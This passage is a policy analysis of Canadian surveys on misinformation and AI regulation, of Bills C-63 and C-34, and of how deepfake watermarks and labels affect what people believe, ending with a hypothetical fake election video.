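A "don't know" answer earns no points. Suppose a respondent rejects the microchip claim, agrees that climate change is increasing natural disasters, and answers "don't know" to the other six statements. They would score two out of eight and fall into the "high" group despite accepting no false claims. Someone who got the same two right and the other six wrong would also score two.

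In the 2022 results, nearly two-thirds of missed points came from "don't know" answers. The average respondent gave about 5.2 correct answers, 1.8 "don't know" answers and 1.0 wrong answer. The index is a reasonable measure of how well people recognize false claims, but "high belief in misinformation" is a misleading name for its lowest-scoring group.

The "high" group was 15% of respondents in 2022, 11% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The Dais says the increase from 2024 to 2025 is not statistically significant, and that the 2022 result is not comparable with the later ones because some of the statements changed.

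Individual statements that stayed the same between surveys are more informative. The share of people who called the false replacement theory true rose from 16% in 2022 to 25% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, while immigration was prominent in Canadian politics. The share who rejected the Ukraine statement fell from 73% to 66% between 2022 and 2025, but most of that drop matched a rise in people who were unsure.

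People who got news from ChatGPT averaged 3.82 correct answers on the index in 2024, compared with 5.36 for all respondents, and were again near the bottom in 2025. The Dais cautions that it can't tell from its data whether ChatGPT causes low scores or attracts people who would have scored poorly anyway.

There are good reasons to think the second explanation is right. ChatGPT users were much younger than average, and younger people scored lower. In 2024, 45% of those under 30 got at least six answers right, compared with 62% of those aged 60 and over. Many respondents also used several news sources, so a low score can't be traced to one of them. People who used no news source scored 3.76, slightly below the ChatGPT group. Since no news source had misled them, their scores suggest that people who follow the news less closely are less familiar with these claims.

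Researchers could find out whether ChatGPT misleads people by randomly assigning some participants to get their news from it for several weeks and others to use news websites, then testing both groups before and after. Neither survey did this. Even if ChatGPT did mislead its users in 2024, that would be weak evidence about the far more capable models now available.

### Views on AI and on regulation

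The 2024 survey appears to be the main poll covering AI that carries Andrey's name, since Lockhart and Tessono wrote *Human or AI?*. The 2024 survey found that 24% of Canadians had used ChatGPT and 4% used it daily. A year later, those shares had risen to 34% and 7%, and 17% of people under 30 used it daily. These figures are almost certainly out of date. By 2026, CIRA found that 52% of people who used generative AI had used it as a search engine in the past year, but only 19% always checked its answers against another source.

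OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was among the companies Canadians trusted least to act in the public interest, along with X and TikTok. This was partly because people were unfamiliar with OpenAI, at least at first; nearly a third of respondents in 2024 did not know whether they trusted it.

In 2024, 82% of Canadians surveyed wanted to require platforms to label deepfakes, including 64% who strongly supported it. But every requirement in that survey had at least 80% support, from removing bots to checking the truth of paid ads. The questions didn't mention drawbacks, such as the risk that platforms would remove legitimate posts by mistake, so the results don't show which requirements Canadians would still want if they had to give something up.

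The surveys come closer to testing this with three pairs of opposing statements. In 2025, 69% said government should intervene to make platforms act responsibly, while the rest said it should have no role. When asked to choose between reducing hate speech, harassment and false information and protecting free expression, 68% put reducing them first. About two-thirds wanted government to address the deliberate spread of false information, rather than agreeing that government can't decide what is true.

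Only about half of respondents chose the pro-regulation statement in all three pairs, while about 15% chose it in none and the remaining third gave mixed answers. Some people evidently want government to regulate platforms but don't trust it to judge what is true, and those two views are consistent. It follows that not everyone in the 69% supports every kind of intervention.

Support for all three statements has also stayed between 64% and 70% since 2022, according to the 2025 report, although its headline message is that "more Canadians support government intervention". Support for specific measures had grown earlier. Between March 2021 and October 2022, strong support for quickly removing hate speech, violent content, bots and similar material rose by 16 to 25 points, mostly because fewer people were neutral.

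The 2025 report similarly overstates dissatisfaction with the tools for blocking and reporting accounts. Of those who had used them, 37% called them effective and 29% ineffective, but according to the introduction, most users find them ineffective. In 2022, Andrey described almost the same result, 39% effective and 28% ineffective, as "relatively positive".

### Does forcing a choice create the majority?

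The paired statements had no "unsure" option, at least in the 2022 and 2024 questionnaires, so people with no firm view had to pick a side. This could have affected the results a lot, since 29% of people were neutral or undecided about banning TikTok when The Dais offered those options in 2025.

An independent poll suggests that a majority would still support regulation if the question were fairer. *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026), a self-funded Angus Reid Institute survey of 1,803 adults conducted online in May 2026, asked whether governments must heavily regulate AI and technology companies "even if it slows development", or should leave them to regulate themselves. Heavy regulation was chosen by 68% and self-regulation by 16%, while 16% were unsure. The Dais asked a different question about a different subject, so the match with its numbers is partly a coincidence. But the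 poll shows that most Canadians will support regulation when they can say they are unsure and when the question mentions that regulation could slow development.

The Angus Reid poll offered only two options, and many people might have preferred moderate regulation. A Leger poll from August 2025 found more support. According to CTV News' *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*, 85% agreed that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. The report mentions no comparable drawback of regulation in the question. The polls differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to wording, but support for regulation in the abstract is probably an upper limit on support for it when its drawbacks are stated.

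Asking people to choose between reducing harm and protecting free expression is also a problem, because someone who wants platforms to remove threats but leave offensive opinions alone can't answer accurately. OpenMedia's *Digital Safety Survey* (2026), on Bill C-34, likewise called the choice between safety and rights a "false choice". OpenMedia is an advocacy group that surveyed its own community, so its results can't show what Canadians in general think, but the objection is sound.

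### Support for a goal and support for a bill

The Dais' *Calls for Government Action Grow as Online Harms Rise* treats the 69% as evidence of a "clear mandate" for Prime Minister Carney's government to act, and asks it to strengthen and pass a revived C-63. The survey supports a general mandate to act better than it supports that bill. Respondents agreed with a statement that government should make platforms act responsibly, but the statement named no bill, regulator or penalty.

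The 2024 survey asked about Bill C-63, and only 9% of respondents were clearly familiar with it. Among the 37% who knew at least something about the bill, 61% were in favour and 20% opposed, so only about 23% of all respondents both knew something about the bill and supported it. The question described the bill as a response to how platforms remove illegal content "such as hate speech", although C-63's duty to remove content did not cover hate speech.

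Support often falls as proposals become more specific. In 2024, 68% wanted government to intervene, but 51% supported a Digital Safety Commissioner with the power to audit platforms and order them to remove illegal content. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because respondents could select several options on the commissioner question and 16% were unsure. In 2022, 87% thought platforms should have to remove illegal content from public pages, but only 40% wanted the same for private messages, so the 87% figure doesn't measure support for a bill that covers both.

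*Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* (Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of respondents thought a social media ban would make children safer online. Opinions varied widely on how platforms should check ages, and one in five respondents were unsure. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found firmer support for particular measures. In that survey, 69% wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people, but between 74% and 80% backed specific safeguards such as parental oversight and limits on data collection.

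Canadians also doubt that regulation can keep pace with AI. The Angus Reid Institute found that 74% thought no government could regulate AI quickly enough, and only 14% thought governments could. Many who want heavy regulation must therefore expect it to fall behind. Support also differed by party, with 84% of 2025 Liberal voters wanting heavy regulation, compared with 52% of Conservative voters.

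## Regulating platforms and deepfakes while protecting free expression

Andrey treats illegal content and misinformation as separate problems. At a November 2023 Industry committee hearing, Liberal MP Viviane LaPointe asked him how to balance free expression with reducing online harm. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he replied that the balance is harder for misinformation than for content such as hate speech, which is "more clearly illegal". For misinformation he preferred "more speech" to censorship. Fact-checkers would add context and platforms would label deepfakes, but the posts would stay up.

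Canadian law gives him good reason to separate the two. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects false statements as well as true ones. According to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a review of the current platform bill, courts read freedom of expression as covering any attempt to convey meaning except violence and threats. Parliament must justify any limit on that freedom, and in 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on spreading false news. A law that made platforms remove misinformation would face a similar challenge and require someone to decide what is false, whereas a label or fact-check lets readers judge for themselves.

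### Recommendation systems and appeals

Andrey also wanted rules for recommendation systems, which typically rank a user's feed by predicting which posts the user will click on, share or comment on. A false but infuriating post can therefore reach millions of people who don't follow its author. A law could require companies to test for this effect and reduce it without making them delete anything.

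He told the committee he was "pleasantly surprised" that the minister's list of high-impact systems included these. He thought AIDA could regulate harmful amplification if online safety law stalled or dealt mainly with child sexual exploitation and terrorism. This was a reasonable fallback in 2023, but both bills died together. The fallback would also have left elections largely unprotected, because AIDA's definition of harm covered only individuals.

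Andrey wanted users to have a right to an explanation and an appeal when platforms remove their posts, as the European Union's Digital Services Act provides. He accepted that large platforms often need automated moderation, but said it makes mistakes, such as when filters aimed at Hamas catch legitimate pro-Palestinian posts. He considered human review "absolutely necessary" for unclear cases.

Even an accurate filter can make many such mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million posts on a platform each day break its rules. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag about 9,500 bad posts and 50,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing all of these by hand would be expensive, which is a reason to reserve human review for unclear cases and appeals.

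In *The Role of Private Online Spaces in Platform Governance*, Andrey argued that without regulation, a few mostly foreign companies decide how to balance expression against harm. Their dependence on advertising can discourage them from acting against harm. On this view, the companies still control speech when governments leave platforms alone.

### Supporters and critics of Bill C-63

Andrey urged the government to move ahead with online safety legislation before Bill C-63 existed, and he co-wrote the 2024 survey by Lockhart and colleagues while the bill was before Parliament. But he does not appear to have taken a public position of his own on the bill's list of harms, removal duty, hate speech penalties or regulator.

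The Dais also spoke about online harms at the United Nations' 2023 Internet Governance Forum. The session listing names Viet Vu, then The Dais' manager of economic research, and not Andrey. The session summary similarly separates illegal content from misinformation, which it calls "harmful but legal". After C-63 died, The Dais asked the government to strengthen it with transparent oversight and clear enforcement deadlines. Lockhart and Tessono had criticized the bill for leaving out misinformation and for not requiring platforms to label or fact-check posts.

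Child protection groups supported C-63 for a different reason. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *New Online Harms Bill is Critical to the Online Protection of Children* called the bill a "pivotal first step". In December 2024 its executive director, Lianna McDonald, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights that the centre sends companies 10,000 to 20,000 removal notices a day. Most concern known images of child sexual abuse, and companies can choose whether to comply. The centre had also handled nearly 4,000 sexual deepfakes of children. "More speech" is not a remedy for such images, because labelling them does not undo the harm of circulating them. Andrey proposed it only for misinformation, so his approach is compatible with a strict duty to remove them.

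At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner objected that C-63 left too much to a regulator that did not yet exist. She promoted her party's alternative, Bill C-412, which would have set out platforms' duties in the law itself and made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. Carol Todd, whose daughter Amanda died by suicide after online sexual blackmail, supported C-63 but also wanted protection while the regulator was being set up.

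In *Explaining Bill C-63, The Online Harms Act*, the free expression group OpenMedia welcomed the bill's targeted measures for young people but objected to its changes to criminal and human rights law. Separating the platform rules from these changes would have removed one of the main objections to the bill. OpenMedia says the government promised in December 2024 to split the bill, but Parliament was prorogued the next month.

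### Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act

Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, largely makes that separation. OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) says the bill repeats much of C-63's first part but could extend to cloud storage, gaming and message boards. The bill targets the same seven kinds of harmful content, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, so it again leaves out misinformation. But it would require social media services to label synthetic content. They would also have 24 hours to take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

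The bill also covers AI chatbots. Operators would have duties on harmful content and crises, and would have to reduce the risk of a chatbot *behaving* harmfully. This last duty is sensible because, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy explains, older rules assume that someone produces material and distributes it to others, whereas a chatbot writes something new for each user. There may be no public post to flag or remove.

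The most disputed provision of Bill C-34 is a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Reuters' *Canada introduces legislation to ban social media for children under 16* (2026) reported that platforms meeting certain safety standards could be exempt. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, supported the bill's duties to act responsibly and protect children but asked MPs to remove the ban. He argued that adults would have to prove their age before any standards for an exemption existed. He counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to Cabinet or the new Digital Safety Commission. In August, France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law, partly because it gave parents no say. privacylawyer.ca's *Why Bill C-34’s Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) argues that the Canadian ban would violate teenagers' freedom of expression.

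MPs also disagree about how to define hate speech, which suggests the category is less clear than Andrey implied. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), C-34 uses a civil law standard based on "vilification and detestation", but the Conservatives want the stricter criminal standard of "intense and extreme" hatred. Supporters of the bill can reply that it sends nobody to prison and doesn't require platforms to remove hate speech. Platforms would have to address it in their safety plans, probably by recommending it less. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

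Deleting a post is different from declining to promote it, as Owen's question suggests, but on a feed ranked by software, a post that the platform never recommends may reach almost nobody. A government rule that targets posts for their content would probably still limit expression, even if that limit is easier to justify than removal. Critics also fear that large fines would lead companies to remove lawful posts to be safe. A right to an explanation and an appeal would help. The government's summary describes complaints about sexual content that platforms fail to remove, but lists no general appeal for people whose posts they take down. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia asked MPs to build protection for rights into the safety plans and make the Commission more independent.

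Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, has made the proposal closest to Andrey's on amplification. She asked the House of Commons heritage committee to amend C-34 to require safety plans to cover recommendation systems, content moderation and addictive design. Andrey does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill.

*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November. By December 5, 2026, the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the government can decide which amendments pass.

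### How watermarks and labels work

Platforms can label a deepfake only if they know AI made it. The simplest way to find out is to ask the person who uploads it, but someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to answer honestly. Lockhart and Tessono found in March 2025 that TikTok relied on users to label AI content, YouTube required users to disclose realistic altered material, and Meta combined disclosure with automated detection. X and Bluesky had no AI labels.

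Another method is to attach a record of a file's origin, as an industry coalition called C2PA does, but a screenshot can lose that record. A watermark is part of the content itself, and Andrey told MPs that watermarking would become very important.

A text watermark can work by changing the odds of each word. A language model chooses each word from many candidates, which its developer can secretly divide into two halves, making the model slightly favour one. Ordinary text would take about 50% of its words from the favoured half, while watermarked text might take 60%. Chance easily produces that difference in a 20-word post (12 words instead of 10), but almost never in a 1,000-word text (600 instead of 500). Rewriting the text weakens the watermark.

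Image and video watermarks use patterns in the pixels, and heavy editing can damage them. People can also use a model that adds no watermark, or switch the feature off if they run the model themselves. A watermark is therefore good evidence that AI made something, but its absence proves very little. Policy Options' *Defending Canada* (2024) warned that simple edits could fool software that looks for other traces of AI.

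Despite these limits, the European Union's AI Act requires clear disclosure of synthetic content from August 2, 2026, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* In Techdirt's *deepfakes* archive, the writer Mike Masnick objects that the burden will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. He has a point about text, because propagandists can avoid the watermarks that honest writers leave in place.

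### Whether labels change what people believe

The Dais study *Human or AI?*, written by Lockhart and Tessono, not Andrey, was mainly an experiment on visible labels. For each of the 2,472 participants, a browser extension rebuilt their Facebook feed from its first 50 posts and added two AI-generated ones. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see those two posts with no label, with a small disclaimer, or behind a full screen they had to click to remove.

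| Result | No label | Full-screen label |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled seeing the first AI post | 46% | 39% |
| Recalled seeing the second AI post | 67% | 43% |
| Called the labelling effective | 39% | 60% |

The small disclaimer did not significantly change any of these results. Among people who recalled the posts, neither label significantly changed whether they believed or would share them.

The finding on visibility is stronger than the one on belief. If the three groups were about equal in size, only 300 to 400 people in each recalled the first post, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five points. Those who clicked through the full screen may also have been unusually curious or trusting. The answers on whether the labelling was effective are hard to interpret, because 39% of people who saw no label said it was.

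Other experiments also cast doubt on simple AI labels. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to believe that AI had made or edited a post, but did not significantly change whether they would like, share or comment on it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that telling readers AI had written a policy argument did not make it less persuasive. This result may not apply to deepfakes, because an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it, but a video is not evidence if the event it shows never happened.

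AI labels can backfire. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which the labels made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible.

The labels' wording may explain some of these results, since "AI-generated" describes how someone made a post, not whether it is true. Lockhart and Tessono cite research in five countries which found that people understood "deepfake" and "manipulated" as signs of misleading content, while "AI-generated" did not prompt them to consider whether content was misleading. They also cite a study of 1,500 people in which warnings on false claims about the war in Ukraine reduced engagement. Of Andrey's two "more speech" measures, fact-checks therefore look more promising than labels that only disclose the use of AI.

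### A fake video days before a vote

Suppose a realistic but fake video of a candidate admitting to taking a bribe appears five days before an election. A million people would see it if platforms did nothing.

A small AI label would probably change little, even if the platform detected the fake in time. A full-screen label might do more. In The Dais' experiment, it reduced the number of people who noticed a post by 15% in one case and 36% in the other. With the same effect here, 640,000 to 850,000 people would still notice the video. A fact-check stating that the candidate never said these words would address the lie directly, but would take time to prepare. Voters who expect labels might also trust an unlabelled copy more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan designed an experiment to test this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*.

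Removing the video would stop people from watching that copy on that platform, though others could upload it again. Removal would be the most damaging response if the platform made a mistake. A candidate could dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and an appeal that succeeded after election day would come too late. C-34 would require a label on the video but not its removal, because a non-sexual fake about bribery fits none of the bill's seven categories.

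Limiting amplification could prevent more exposure than a label while leaving the video available. If 50,000 of the million people would see it through accounts they follow or links from friends, and the rest through recommendations, pausing recommendations could keep it from most of them. The pause would not stop the video from spreading through private messages. The best response is probably to pause recommendations briefly while people check the video, then add a prominent fact-check if it is false. The person who posted it should get an explanation and an appeal decided within hours. This combines several of Andrey's proposals, but he does not appear to have set out a rule for election deepfakes. His main recorded point about elections is that interference in them is a collective harm.

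Canada's 2025 federal election produced fewer deepfakes than many had feared. Halfway through the campaign, CTV News' *Surprises and old patterns* (2025) reported no flood of them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) later found that 5.86% of election-related images on X, Bluesky and Reddit were deepfakes. Most were benign, and the harmful ones attracted little attention. Right-leaning accounts shared deepfakes more often, frequently to defame someone.

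That study did not cover Facebook, where McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025) describes a surge of fraudulent ads and fake videos that impersonated news outlets and politicians such as Mark Carney, often to promote scams. The scammers would not have labelled their own ads. Requiring platforms to verify advertisers would probably reduce this kind of deepfake more than asking users to disclose AI content, and would put little burden on ordinary political speech.
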